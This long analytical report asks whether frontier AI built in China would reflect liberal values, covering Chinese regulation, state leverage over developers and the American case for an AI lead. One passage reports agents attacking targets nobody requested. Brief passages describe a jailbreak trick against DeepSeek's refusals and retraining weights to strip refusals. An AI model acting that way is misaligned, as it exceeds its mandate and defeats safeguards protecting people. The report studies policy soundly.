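# Would Frontier AI Built in China Reflect Liberal Values?

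## What does the question mean?

American and Chinese companies build nearly all of the world's most capable AI systems, and the American ones are ahead. Many Western officials and AI companies want the American companies to stay ahead because they think a Chinese lead would be dangerous. Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, has described a scenario for 2028 in which democracies hold a "commanding lead", and urges policymakers to bring it about.

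In *Why Should I Assume CCP AGI is Worse Than USG AGI?*, an April post on the discussion forum LessWrong, Tomás B. (2025) asked for the argument that AGI controlled by China would be worse than AGI controlled by the United States. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means a system that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. The CCP is the Chinese Communist Party, which controls the Chinese state, and USG is the United States government. Tomás B. granted, for the sake of argument, that an AGI would serve the national interest of whichever great power controlled it, but saw no argument that the American one would be better, especially for someone who, like Tomás B., is a citizen of neither country.

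Many people replied, some with a government in mind, some a company, and some the model itself. One pointed to American voters, courts, newspapers and nonprofits, which can get in the way of anyone who tries to seize power with an early AGI. Another argued that American models absorb the country's written ideals about rights. A third asked whether Chinese labs had published safety plans as detailed as the American ones, or whether their staff had ever resigned in protest. A fourth expected the CCP to share the wealth from AGI more fairly, and considered that at least a hundred times as important as free speech.

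### The model, the developer and the state

"Would frontier AI built in China reflect liberal values?" can be a question about what the model expresses, such as its answer when asked whether a journalist should be free to mock a president. It can also be about what the developer is free to do, such as release a model that criticises the government or turn down a contract with the police. Or it can be about what the state does with the model once it exists.

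The answers can differ, as an invented case shows. A woman in Chengdu tells a Chinese chatbot that she wants to leave her husband and that her parents forbid it. The chatbot replies that the decision is hers, explains the thirty-day waiting period for a divorce by agreement, and adds that she can sue if her husband will not agree. A liberal would find little to object to in this reply. In the same week, a city police department uses the same model to summarise residents' complaints and rank residents by how likely they are to travel to Beijing to petition the central government. This work does not depend on what the model says about divorce, and nothing in the woman's conversation would have warned anyone about it.

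Conversely, a model that recites Beijing's position on Taiwan may be used to transcribe interviews on a laptop in a Berlin newsroom, where the Chinese police have no power over anyone. And the engineers who built it may all be liberals and still have no practical way to refuse an official who wants their help. How far that describes China is a question of law and practice that needs separate treatment.

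A model's values could limit its use in one way, by leading it to refuse the job. A system firmly opposed to political policing could decline to rank the petitioners. But anyone who has the model's weights, the numbers that training produces, can usually train it to stop refusing, and a police ministry would have strong reason to do so. So a chatbot's good answers are weak evidence of how a state would use it. A chatbot's refusal to discuss the 1989 killings around Tiananmen Square shows that censorship exists, which was already known, but it is little evidence of what the same government would do with a system far more capable than any it has now.

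### What counts as liberal

In this report, "liberal values" means free expression, privacy from the state, equal rights, and power limited by law, courts and elections. This is the meaning used in political philosophy and has little to do with the American party label. Most of these values apply to models, developers and states alike. To protect privacy, for example, a model can decline to guess a named person's religion from their shopping, a developer can contest a demand for chat logs in court where judges are free to rule in its favor, and a state can require its police to get a warrant. Elections are the exception because only a state can hold them, though a model can speak well of them.

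Neither country meets this standard in full, so the comparison is one of degree, and much of it depends on who can enforce their rights against those in power. China's constitution promises freedom of speech, of the press and of assembly, but no Chinese court will enforce those promises against the Party. American courts do rule against the government. But the United States denied most Black Southerners the vote in practice until the 1960s, and its constitution gives foreigners living abroad very little protection, which is directly relevant to the worry of a non-citizen like Tomás B. Even a commenter who favoured the American side in that discussion thought both countries had deep flaws, and that President Trump was trying to weaken the checks on his own office.

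"Western" and "liberal" also mean different things. Spain was a dictatorship until 1975, and Hungary's prime minister Viktor Orbán announced in 2014 that he was building an illiberal state. Japan and South Korea are liberal democracies but not Western. The difference matters for measurement because researchers often study a model's values by giving it an opinion survey and seeing which country's respondents its answers most resemble. A model's answers could resemble those of Danes on divorce and religion but still support requiring newspapers to have a government licence. The survey results would then classify the model as Western even though it is illiberal by the definition used here.

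Measuring AI against liberal values also leaves out other values, such as economic equality. The commenter who cared most about sharing wealth would not be moved by a low Chinese score on free expression. That commenter could still be wrong about the facts. Another participant replied that Xi Jinping, the CCP's leader, opposes what he calls "welfarism", and that American voters get a chance to change course every few years while Chinese citizens do not. But whether equality should outweigh liberty is a disagreement about values, and no finding about AI will settle it. Liberal values are the right measure for the narrower reason that Western governments and companies appeal to them when they say that America must stay ahead.

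### Chinese culture and CCP rule

The CCP is illiberal, but Taiwan's history suggests that Chinese values need not be. Most of Taiwan's 23 million people are of Han Chinese descent, Mandarin is the main language, and family customs and religion have much in common with those in mainland China. The CCP has never governed Taiwan. The Nationalist party, which lost the civil war on the mainland, ruled the island under martial law from 1949 to 1987 and jailed and executed its opponents. Taiwan held its first direct presidential election in 1996, the opposition won the next one in 2000, and in 2019 the legislature made Taiwan the first place in Asia to legalise same-sex marriage.

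Taiwan went from a police state to a liberal democracy within one lifetime while its culture stayed much the same, so that culture does not rule out liberal government. This does not show what the mainland would be like without the CCP, because Taiwan is small, spent fifty years as a Japanese colony, and relies on American protection, and any of these may have mattered.

A rough way to tell whether a Chinese model's answer reflects culture or a government's position is to ask whether the answer would be unremarkable in Taipei. If the model answers that grown children should support their parents, that probably would be unremarkable there, and the answer reflects culture. If it answers that Taiwan has always been an inalienable part of China, it is repeating the Chinese government's position, which many Mandarin speakers in Taipei would reject.

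### How values get into a model

Developers make a language model in stages, and values can enter at each of them.

In pretraining, the model processes trillions of words and adjusts its weights to predict what comes next. It learns what people tend to say, and with it what they treat as normal, shameful or not worth mentioning. Nobody writes values in at this stage, but the developer does choose which sites and languages to include and what to cut. The LessWrong commenter who thought American ideals enter American models "by default" was describing this stage. But Chinese developers can collect the public English-language web too, so a company's nationality doesn't determine where its model's training text comes from.

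Post-training is more deliberate. The developer shows the model examples of good answers, then has it produce many answers and rewards those rated higher by human raters or by another model using written guidelines. This training shapes how blunt or tactful the model is and which requests it declines. Two companies could start from the same pretrained model and end up with assistants that answer political questions differently.

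A company that runs a chatbot can also add filters outside the model, which scan each question and draft answer and block what the company must not show. It can also give the model standing instructions that the user never sees. Neither changes the model's weights. The same model may therefore answer a question when a researcher runs it on a private machine but dodge it in the company's app, so readers of a study of Chinese censorship first need to know which of the two the researchers tested.

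The difference matters because many leading Chinese models are open-weight, meaning anyone can download them. When the Beijing company Moonshot AI announced its Kimi K3 model in July 2026, Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) explained that open weights would let companies and governments customise it and run it on their own systems. A downloaded model doesn't include the company's filters, but it keeps what post-training put into the weights until somebody retrains it. The developer has little say over how others do that. An exile group can remove the Party line, and a police department can remove the ethical limits.

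Values can also enter a model through distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the outputs of a stronger one. The new model can pick up the stronger model's phrasing, refusals and perhaps opinions along with its skills. *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that US agencies have accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models, though analysts cited there doubted that this was the only explanation for Chinese progress. In *On Kimi K3*, the blogger thezvi judged that model "somewhat distilled". If that is right, people in San Francisco chose some of the values that Chinese models now express. Anthropic wants governments to disrupt distillation because it helps Chinese companies catch up. Disrupting it might also stop some liberal habits from reaching Chinese models, though that concern deserves little weight until the strength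 of the effect is known.

### Who builds the models, and who governs them

*China closes AI technology gap with the U.S.* (Chan and Castillo, 2026) names the four Chinese developers that come up repeatedly: Moonshot AI, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba. DeepSeek grew out of a hedge fund. Alibaba is a large e-commerce and cloud-computing company whose models are called Qwen. Researchers from Tsinghua University founded Z.ai in 2019, and its shares began trading in Hong Kong in January 2026. By July, its market value was $65 billion, on revenue of $105 million the year before, according to CAISI, the US government's AI testing center. ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu and Huawei also train large models, and Huawei makes the chips that Chinese companies use in place of Nvidia's.

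In *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, Gul (2026) contrasts three American frontier companies with a changing group of dozens in China. The number of companies affects a developer's freedom, because one company's refusal to work with the police would barely hinder them if the state had dozens of capable suppliers.

On the government side, the agency that decides what a chatbot may say is separate from the one that would use a model to find a suspect. The Cyberspace Administration of China polices online content and leads the regulation of chatbots, while the Ministry of Public Security runs the police. The National Development and Reform Commission and the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology handle planning and industrial policy. The Ministry of State Security is the civilian intelligence service, and the People's Liberation Army answers to the Party.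 Brookings, a Washington think tank, notes that the military and security agencies have long wanted AI for both defence and attack.

### How far behind is China?

The question is conditional because, as of December 2026, China is not at the frontier. According to the research group Epoch AI, every frontier model from 2023 through 2025 was American, and Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14. CAISI put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind in April 2026. Kimi K3 then beat the best American models on one set of coding tests, but thezvi still placed it at least four months behind, more likely six, and suspected that it did better on benchmarks than in practice. In November, Dan Wang put the American lead at six to nine months in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*. The gap looks trivial by other measures. Caixin Global (2026) reported a Stanford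 finding that the two countries' best models were only 2.7% apart in performance. This need not conflict with the estimates in months, since small differences in score can take months to close.

The gap in computing power is much wider. Wang puts the American advantage at about seven to one, and *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack 2026) puts it at nine to one. China's main obstacle is chips, which need high-bandwidth memory, a scarce component. Epoch AI estimates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times China's usable domestic supply of this memory in 2028, its output would be only about 11% of Nvidia's. Parrack argues that the American advantage in computing power will matter more as AI improves, since a country with more computing power can run more AI researchers and experiments at once. If so, the American lead in models could grow.

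Both sides of the argument tend to miss a point made in one reply to Tomás B., that hardly anyone gets to choose between AGI in America and AGI in China. The choice is more often whether China gets there six to twelve months after the United States or three to six months after.

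## Who says a Chinese lead would be dangerous, and why?

Anthropic has made the fullest public case that those few months matter. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has argued in a series of essays since 2024 for keeping China behind, and its policy staff have done the same before Congress. American officials and rival companies reach the same conclusion, sometimes for quite different reasons.

### The argument in five premises

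The strongest version combines points from several of these writings. Its fifth premise is also its practical conclusion.

1. The builder's political system shapes how people use AI. Jack Clark (2025), a co-founder of Anthropic, told a House committee that AI built in authoritarian countries will be "inescapably intertwined and imbued with authoritarianism", whatever its engineers would prefer. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper from May, makes a narrower claim: political systems shape the rules for developing and deploying AI, and those rules help determine whose interests it serves. The narrower claim could hold even if every Chinese chatbot gave liberal answers. It depends on how much control the Chinese state has over AI developers. Clark's claim depends as well on what values Chinese models express and how they are censored.

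2. The CCP already uses AI for repression. Anthropic points to censorship, state hacking and Xinjiang, the western region where security agencies watch Uyghurs and other minorities with facial recognition, biometric data and surveillance of their communications. To test this premise, one has to look at how the Chinese state uses AI on its own population. The argument also needs a contrast, so it matters whether the United States limits state use of AI more effectively.

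3. Powerful AI would remove the CCP's dependence on human enforcers. A dictator needs police, censors and soldiers, and some of them will refuse an order they find monstrous. In 1989 Xu Qinxian, the general commanding China's 38th Army, refused to lead troops against the protesters in Beijing. The Party found other commanders and sent Xu to prison, so this was a weak limit even then, but drones built to obey would not refuse at all. Whether more capable AI would make Chinese rule harsher or milder is the question here, and most of the systems involved do not exist yet.

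4. A lead in AI gives a country military or economic power over others. Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, an essay from June 2026, imagines a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" with 100 million inhabitants, of whom 10 million work on military strategy, another 10 million on making drones, and so on. A nation that faced such a rival while three years behind could be like medieval swordsmen facing Marines from the Second World War. Anthropic's paper has a nearer example, the company's own Claude Mythos Preview, a model that can find software flaws and chain them together. Had a Chinese lab built such a model first, the CCP could have used it to get further into American infrastructure. The way the two countries already use AI in war and abroad gives some evidence about what either would do with a lead.

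5. Democracies must therefore stay ahead. Someone could accept everything above and still reject this step, because racing has dangers of its own. That leaves the question of whether a difference in values justifies racing.

The claims about repression are about people in China, and the claim about military power is about people everywhere else. An American lead might protect Taiwan or Japan from a Chinese drone army, but it would do less for someone in Xinjiang, because a government can automate its police with a model two years behind the best American one. Denying China chips might help people in Xinjiang more, since watching a whole population takes a lot of computing power. *AI and nationalism are a deadly combination*, a reply to Amodei on the Effective Altruism Forum, called his argument strange partly because he concedes that the Chinese people are most likely to suffer.

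### How the argument developed, 2017 to 2025

In 2017 China's State Council published a plan to make the country a world leader in AI by 2030. According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, American fears of losing such a race began with that plan. The defense contractor Booz Allen and the think tank CSIS soon ran a sponsored article in *The Atlantic* that compared the AI race to the space race.

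The National Security Commission on AI, which Congress set up and former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt led, reported in 2021 that the United States was not ready to compete. It asked for a fivefold rise in the Pentagon's AI spending, more federal research money and tighter controls on chipmaking equipment. It also called China's domestic use of AI a chilling precedent for anyone who cares about individual liberty. In October 2022 the Biden administration put broad export controls on advanced chips. According to Transformer, several of the people behind the controls had worked at the commission or at CSET, a Georgetown University research center.

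ChatGPT came out a month later, and the argument became more drastic. Some officials now thought that AGI might arrive soon and suddenly, and that whoever had it first would gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead too large for any rival to resist. Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had left OpenAI, made the starkest version of this argument in 2024. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, he compared the military advantage from superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, to that from nuclear weapons. He wrote that authoritarians could use it to conquer the world and enforce total control at home. He also wanted a long lead for safety reasons, because both sides in a close race would abandon caution.

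Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made a milder case in *The Washington Post* that July. He wrote that the world would get either a democratic vision of AI, led by the United States and its allies, or an authoritarian one. In October Amodei published *Machines of Loving Grace*, which is mostly about curing disease and economic growth but also describes an "entente" strategy that he credited to a draft from the RAND think tank. Under this strategy, a coalition of democracies would build powerful AI quickly while keeping key chips from its rivals. It would then offer other countries a share of the benefits if they stopped competing with democracies, and face the rest with a stronger military.

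By this point the aim had grown from keeping up with China to changing how other countries are governed. That goes well beyond what the five premises require, because a country can want to avoid being conquered without wanting to change other countries' political systems.

In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a model that came close to the best American ones. Amodei wrote that R1 made export controls "even more existentially important", and discussed the line soon afterwards in an interview with the newsletter ChinaTalk. David Sacks, then the White House's AI chief, took R1 as evidence that President Trump had been right to scrap Biden's executive order on AI, which Sacks thought had hamstrung American companies. After the Paris AI summit in February, Anthropic complained that governments had paid too little attention to keeping democracies in the lead. In December Tarun Chhabra (2025),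 who had moved from Biden's White House to Anthropic, told a Senate committee that access to chips and chipmaking tools was the most important controllable factor that could let the CCP close the gap.

### Amodei's ranking of threats

*The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay from January 2026, is Amodei's longest treatment of the subject and describes four ways AI could help someone seize or keep power. Swarms of armed drones could put down any protest. Surveillance systems could read all of a country's messages and list everyone who disagrees with the government, including people who have never said so openly. Chatbots with years of information about a person could change that person's political opinions. An AI adviser, a "virtual Bismarck", could plan strategy for whoever owned it.

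He then ranks the actors he worries about in order of severity:

| Rank | Actor | Amodei's reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The CCP | Second in AI capability, autocratic, and already running a high-tech surveillance state |
| 2 | Democracies competitive in AI | So few people can operate AI tools that leaders could get around the usual safeguards, some of which are already eroding |
| 3 | Non-democratic countries with large datacenters | They could seize the datacenters and the AI running in them, though they cannot build frontier models |
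| 4 | AI companies | They have the computing power, the expertise and daily contact with millions of users, but lack a state's legitimacy and infrastructure |

Amodei admits that the last entry is awkward for the head of an AI company. The second matters more to the comparison with China, because an American president with an obedient drone army would also need fewer willing human enforcers. Amodei thinks that the American constitution would probably allow the government to record every conversation on every street corner, and that AI could infer most citizens' loyalties from the recordings. He wants new laws against this. He argues that democracies should use AI for national defense in every way except those that would make them more like their autocratic adversaries.

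The case for an American lead depends on the American government's power staying limited, and Amodei says such limits are weakening in some democracies. The American and Chinese governments still differ, because Americans can use even weakened limits to resist their government.

Amodei also argues that nuclear weapons might not deter an AI-enabled conquest. He writes that powerful AI might find nuclear submarines or disable the satellites that detect launches, and that a country might fall to surveillance and propaganda without any clear moment when a nuclear threat made sense. He presents these as possibilities and says the stakes are too high to assume they won't happen. That is a reasonable argument for caution, but it does not show that a lead in AI would let one nuclear power dominate another.

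### Two scenarios for 2028

Anthropic's May 2026 paper describes two scenarios for 2028, by which time the company expects AI to be transforming science and the economy. They differ mainly in whether Washington tightens its controls on chips and on Chinese access to American models.

In the better scenario, it does, and American models are 12 to 24 months ahead of Chinese ones, with the lead growing. The few companies at the frontier are all in the United States. When they make an advance as large as Mythos Preview, China doesn't have anything similar until 2029 or 2030, and democracies use the time to set rules. The world economy runs on American AI, while Chinese companies compete only in a small group of autocracies. Democracies use their better AI to keep Chinese hackers out of their networks. More countries join the American side because its technology is better. Its larger market and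 ability to attract talent extend the lead, and Washington has more to bargain with when it wants Beijing's cooperation on AI governance or trade.

In the worse scenario, Washington does nothing or loosens its controls, and Chinese models are only a few months behind American ones because of distillation, smuggled chips and computing power rented abroad. China makes up for the remaining gap by putting AI into its economy and security services faster than the United States does. Chinese military hackers get into critical systems in most countries. Huawei and Alibaba fill poorer countries with datacenters that run cheaper, second-tier models on older chips, which gives Beijing influence over those markets.

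In this second scenario, Chinese companies are a few months behind American ones, about where they are now, although the paper's introduction says they might overtake them. Anthropic fears a close race as well as a Chinese victory, because companies under pressure release models before testing them properly and governments hesitate to regulate. The paper supports this worry with evidence that Chinese developers take fewer precautions. Only three of 13 leading Chinese labs had published any safety evaluations as of 2025. CAISI found that one version of DeepSeek's R1 complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests when testers used a common trick for getting around refusals, compared with 8% for American models.

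The lead of 12 to 24 months is a goal, which Anthropic says "may be possible" to lock in if the United States acts soon. Its case rests on computing power. Anthropic expects Huawei to produce just 4% as much of it as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027, and cites an estimate that tighter controls would leave the United States with about 11 times as much as China's AI sector. Estimating the lead in months also requires judging how far Chinese companies can make up the difference with talent, better algorithms and distillation. They have managed to so far, though Anthropic blames much of that on the loopholes it wants closed.

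Even a 24-month lead would be shorter than the three years in Amodei's comparison with medieval swordsmen, and the actual lead is well under one year. His comparison might still fit if AI speeds up its own development, because a year in 2028 could then bring more progress than three years did before. But that claim needs a separate argument, and how much military power a lead would give depends partly on whether it is true.

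The paper also drops part of the 2024 argument. It says the word "race" wrongly suggests a finish line, and it describes a lasting contest over the quality of models, their adoption at home, their distribution abroad and political stability.

### The position in late 2026

In September 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called for slower AI progress because AI had begun to speed up its own development and a swarm of AI agents had carried out cyberattacks on targets nobody had asked them to attack. Amodei proposed putting outside evaluators inside AI companies, then agreeing on limits among companies in democracies, and then trying to coordinate with authoritarian governments. But he also wrote that democracies could slow down only by as much as their lead over projects associated with the CCP.

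*The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) quotes the argument that Chinese projects would run risks of losing control of AI that American companies "are carefully preventing", and that if they kept control, they could dominate democracies militarily, for example with drones. The quoted passage does not mention repression inside China, which is prominent in the January essay, so a reader could accept the argument while rejecting everything Amodei has written about human enforcers. Bauschard agrees that the United States cannot simply stop, but finds the claim of grave danger "more asserted than demonstrated".

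The essay also asked Washington not to sell China powerful chips or chipmaking equipment. *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reported that China's commerce ministry called this further proof that the United States was pursuing "technological hegemony in AI". Chinese technology commentator Xiang Ligang complained that Amodei wanted China's cooperation while trying to hold it back. Amodei kept both aims in November, when *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) welcomed a new US-China hotline for reporting AI incidents and repeated that authoritarian states must not build AI first. The same essay says that American companies are "rarely more than 6-12 months ahead" of Chinese models, as quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026).

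The Trump administration also wants to stay ahead, but it talks more about American dominance than about democracy. Its 2025 AI Action Plan begins by saying the country is in "a race to achieve global dominance". Sacks defined winning as a world that runs on American technology. Amodei said he agreed with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent about the danger of a Chinese lead. Bessent wrote that the real threat to AI safety was letting "any nation other than the United States" set the global standard. Taken literally, that rules out Britain and Japan as well as China, so concern for liberal values could not justify it.

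US policy towards Beijing changed from week to week that autumn. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported on September 26 that the two governments would begin talks by November. Three days later Trump signed an order to replace the term "artificial intelligence", and the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) called the period the era of super intelligence. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the terms for AI companies as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and policing themselves. By October 2, Trump had turned down appeals for joint safety work with China and announced a voluntary accord with the leaders of six American companies, according to The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026).

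### Who gains from the argument

Companies have cited competition with China to resist regulation since at least 2018. That year, after the Cambridge Analytica scandal over the misuse of Facebook users' data, Mark Zuckerberg warned the Senate that limits on innovation in areas such as facial recognition would make the United States fall behind Chinese competitors. In 2024 California considered SB 1047, a bill that would have required safety tests for powerful models. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website warning that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". In 2025 the American Edge Project, which Meta funds, ran advertisements about the race with China while its chief executive attacked state AI laws. Leading the Future, a political fund started by Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's Greg Brockman, has raised over $100 million and opposes policies that it says would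 help China gain "global AI superiority".

Others have used the argument to ask for money. Transformer's history includes all of the cases below. It cites a *New Yorker* report that Altman told American intelligence officials in 2017 that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions in government funding to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. OpenAI's 2025 submission on the AI Action Plan mentions China more than 30 times, including as a reason to loosen copyright limits on training data. Scale AI and Palantir warned about China while winning Pentagon contracts. Aschenbrenner started a hedge fund that invests in the chips, energy and datacenters his essay called for, and it is now said to manage over $1.5 billion.

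Anthropic uses the argument differently, mainly to call for export controls, and it supports safety laws, including some of the state laws that other companies oppose. It still gains from these controls. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University pointed out that Anthropic competes with Chinese open-source models, and measures against distillation would protect its products from cheaper imitations. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, noted that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow down and was preparing to sell shares to the public, which it did in November. But some of its choices cost it money, such as its 2025 decision to stop serving companies anywhere in the world that are majority-owned by Chinese ones.

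Transformer also discloses a connection. Its main funder, formerly called Open Philanthropy, has funded CSET and RAND and has close links with Anthropic. The article criticises people in that same circle, so the connection is no reason to discount the criticism.

None of this shows that the argument is wrong. The evidence of surveillance in Xinjiang, for example, does not depend on Anthropic's honesty. Transformer raises a better, factual objection, which is that China's main plan for AI, the AI+ Initiative, does not mention AGI.

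Motives matter more when a claim rests on the speaker's word than when it can be checked. Altman wanted funding when he said that there was a Chinese Manhattan Project, so his word alone was not a good reason to believe it. Motives matter somewhat less for predictions about what AI will do to police forces and armies. There are no records to check, and many of the people who know the technology best own shares in AI companies, so their forecasts deserve some skepticism but can't be ignored. The argument's popularity in Washington is weak evidence for it, since companies have paid to spread it.

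Having an interest in the outcome doesn't make someone's argument wrong, and the critics have interests too. Nvidia, which calls export controls "misguided", sells the chips they restrict, and China's commerce ministry answers to the government that Amodei accuses.

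## How much control does the Chinese state have over AI developers?

Jack Clark told Congress that Chinese AI would reflect authoritarianism whatever its engineers preferred. Whether it does depends on what officials can make developers do and how often they use that power. Their most detailed rules cover public chatbots. Their power over the rest of a developer's work comes from broader laws and undisclosed pressure.

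### Getting a chatbot approved

The Cyberspace Administration and six other agencies issued the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services in July 2023. Article 4 requires anyone who provides or uses such a service to "adhere to the core socialist values" (quoted from the law firm Sidley's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023)). The Party lists twelve such values, including democracy, freedom, equality and the rule of law, so the phrase alone would exclude very little. The article excludes much more by banning content that incites subversion of state power or the overthrow of the socialist system, harms the national image, or undermines national unity and social stability. It also bans obscenity and the promotion of terrorism, as many democracies do.

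Article 9 of China's 2023 Interim Measures for generative AI services holds the provider responsible for what its model generates, much as if the company had written it. Under Article 14, a company that finds illegal content must stop it, retrain the model and report to the authorities. Article 17 requires a security assessment and a filing with the Cyberspace Administration for any service that could shape public opinion or mobilise people, which in practice includes any general-purpose chatbot. By the end of March 2025, 346 services had completed the filing.

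The agencies' April 2023 draft, which appears in AGORA's *Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, was stricter. It required generated content to "reflect" the socialist core values and contain no false information, a standard no language model could meet. The final text bans only information that is both false and harmful. According to The Decoder's *China demands public generative AI conform to core values of socialism*, the agencies also dropped a threatened fine of up to 100,000 yuan, limited security reviews to services offered to the public, and asked companies to take effective measures, where the draft had demanded results. The agencies kept the power to suspend a service.

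### The test a model has to pass

A national standard in force since November 2025, GB/T 45654-2025, quantifies these duties. The "T" marks it as recommended rather than compulsory, but it was written partly to support the filing process, so a company that ignored it would have to satisfy regulators some other way. CSET's English translation, *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026), lists 31 risks. Eight come under core socialist values and nine are forms of discrimination. The others include invasion of privacy, theft of trade secrets and unreliable medical information.

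| What the assessor checks | Sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, by hand | At least 4,000 items of each type, such as text or images | 96% free of illegal or "unhealthy" content |
| Answers to risky questions | At least 1,000, from a bank of 2,000 or more | 90% free of all 31 risks |
| Questions the model should refuse | At least 300, from a bank of 500 or more | Refuses at least 95% |
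| Questions the model should answer | At least 300, from a bank of 500 or more | Refuses no more than 5% |

A model could reach the 90% mark even if it gave an unacceptable answer to every question that is mainly about protecting the state. Only three of the eight risks under core socialist values fit that description: subversion, harm to national security or image, and separatism or social instability. The bank needs at least 50 questions on each, or 150 out of 2,000, and a model that failed only those 150 would score 92.5%. It would then fail the refusal test, where at least 60 of the 500 questions, or 12%, must cover the same three risks and a model may miss only 5%.

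The questions a model should answer have to cover China's political system, history, ethnic groups and "heroic martyrs", so a developer can't pass by making its model refuse everything political. The model has to discuss these subjects acceptably.

The 90% mark applies to the model's output before any further processing. If assessors follow that definition, a filter in the app won't help a model reach the mark, so the developer has to train acceptable answers into the weights. The standard also bars a company from training on a source if more than 5% of a sample from it is illegal or unhealthy, a limit that a Chinese-language newspaper run by exiles would probably exceed.

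It is less clear how strictly officials apply these requirements. The Financial Times reported in 2024 that officials were testing models from ByteDance, Alibaba, Moonshot and others with batches of questions, many about political sensitivities and Xi Jinping, and that one company had failed at first without learning exactly why. CSET's editors doubt that the government can enforce the more demanding parts of the 2025 standard in an industry where competition is fierce and new models appear constantly. DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud, Baidu and MiniMax helped draft that standard, as did a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security.

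### More rules, but no AI law

Since September 2025 companies have also had to label AI-generated content. *China's CAC Moves to Active AI Enforcement in 2026* (Mills, 2026) reports that the Cyberspace Administration punished ByteDance's video and image apps Jianying and Jimeng AI for breaking the labelling rules. A revision of the Cybersecurity Law added a clause on AI, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23*.

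In September 2026 TC260, the committee behind the chatbot standard, published its *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), which covers open-source models and AI agents, systems that carry out tasks by themselves. The framework isn't binding, but in 华侨网's *人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), a transcript of a Chinese television interview, the legal scholar Wen Yuheng compares it to a ruler that regulators can measure companies against. Much of China's control over AI works this way, and officials can let a company know they are unhappy with it even if it has broken no law.

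China still has no general AI law. The State Council planned to submit a draft in 2023 and again in 2024, then left it out of its 2025 plan. Groups of legal scholars, including one based at Nanjing University, have written their own drafts. Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026) reported that the National Development and Reform Commission said on November 3, 2026 that comprehensive AI legislation would move faster. Three days later the legislature finished a session in which it passed other laws but none on AI, according to Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026).

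A general law might give developers firmer rights as well as duties. At present, ministries can change most of the rules themselves.

### Powers that reach beyond chatbots

Western officials most often cite the National Intelligence Law of 2017. Under Article 7, every organisation and citizen must support, assist and cooperate with intelligence work and keep its secrets. Article 14 allows intelligence agencies to request that help, and Article 28 allows up to 15 days' detention for obstructing them, or longer if the obstruction is a crime. Article 8 requires the agencies to respect human rights and lawful interests, but no independent court would enforce this. Jeremy Daum, a Yale scholar who founded the website China Law Translate, has argued that the law matters less than foreigners suppose, since Chinese security agencies could pressure companies without it.

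No agency is publicly known to have used this law against an AI developer. That is weak evidence of restraint, because the company would have to keep the request secret. In June 2025 an American official told Reuters, without publishing evidence, that DeepSeek had "willingly" helped Chinese military and intelligence operations and would probably continue. If the claim is true, the state may not have needed to compel DeepSeek.

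State control over reports of software vulnerabilities is better documented. Since September 2021, companies have had to report flaws in their own products to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within two days. They may not give details of an undisclosed flaw to anyone abroad except the maker of the affected product. The rules encourage people to report flaws in other companies' software but don't require it. Even so, the ministry suspended a partnership with Alibaba Cloud for six months because the company had not promptly told the government about a severe flaw in Log4j, a free logging tool used worldwide. An Alibaba Cloud engineer had found the flaw and told Log4j's American maintainers. Microsoft has since suggested that the reporting rules help Chinese state hackers stockpile flaws.

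This matters more now that AI can find large numbers of software flaws. Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations to help them fix their software. A Chinese developer with a similar model could warn each foreign software maker about flaws in its own products, but could not share a list of unfixed flaws with a foreign security firm. If it learned from Alibaba's experience, it would also tell the ministry early.

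The CCP also has members inside the companies. Any workplace with three or more Party members must form a Party organisation, and the Company Law requires the company to accommodate it. In a state-owned company, the Party committee helps decide major questions. In a private one, its official job is to promote Party policy and see that the company obeys the law, and it has no formal vote on what the company builds. By the Party's own count, 73% of private companies had such an organisation at the end of 2017. Little is known about what these committees do at AI companies. Some may do little more than hold study sessions, but even these committees give officials a contact inside the company.

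State shareholdings can bring more definite rights. In 2021 state investors, including a fund linked to the Cyberspace Administration, bought 1% of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary and gained the right to appoint one of its three directors. They chose an official with a background in propaganda. But many state stakes are ordinary local investments. Funds belonging to Hangzhou, Zhuhai and Chengdu put money into Z.ai in 2025, and Chinese cities invest in many kinds of companies that they hope will bring jobs and tax revenue.

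Chinese law gives the government broad power to restrict travel abroad, but evidence of restrictions on AI developers comes from press reports. Article 12 of the Exit and Entry Administration Law allows the government to stop citizens from leaving if their departure might endanger national security or interests. In early 2025, The Wall Street Journal reported that officials had told leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid visiting the United States, and The Information reported that some DeepSeek employees had handed in their passports to the company. An engineer under such restrictions can still resign, but would find it hard to take the work abroad.

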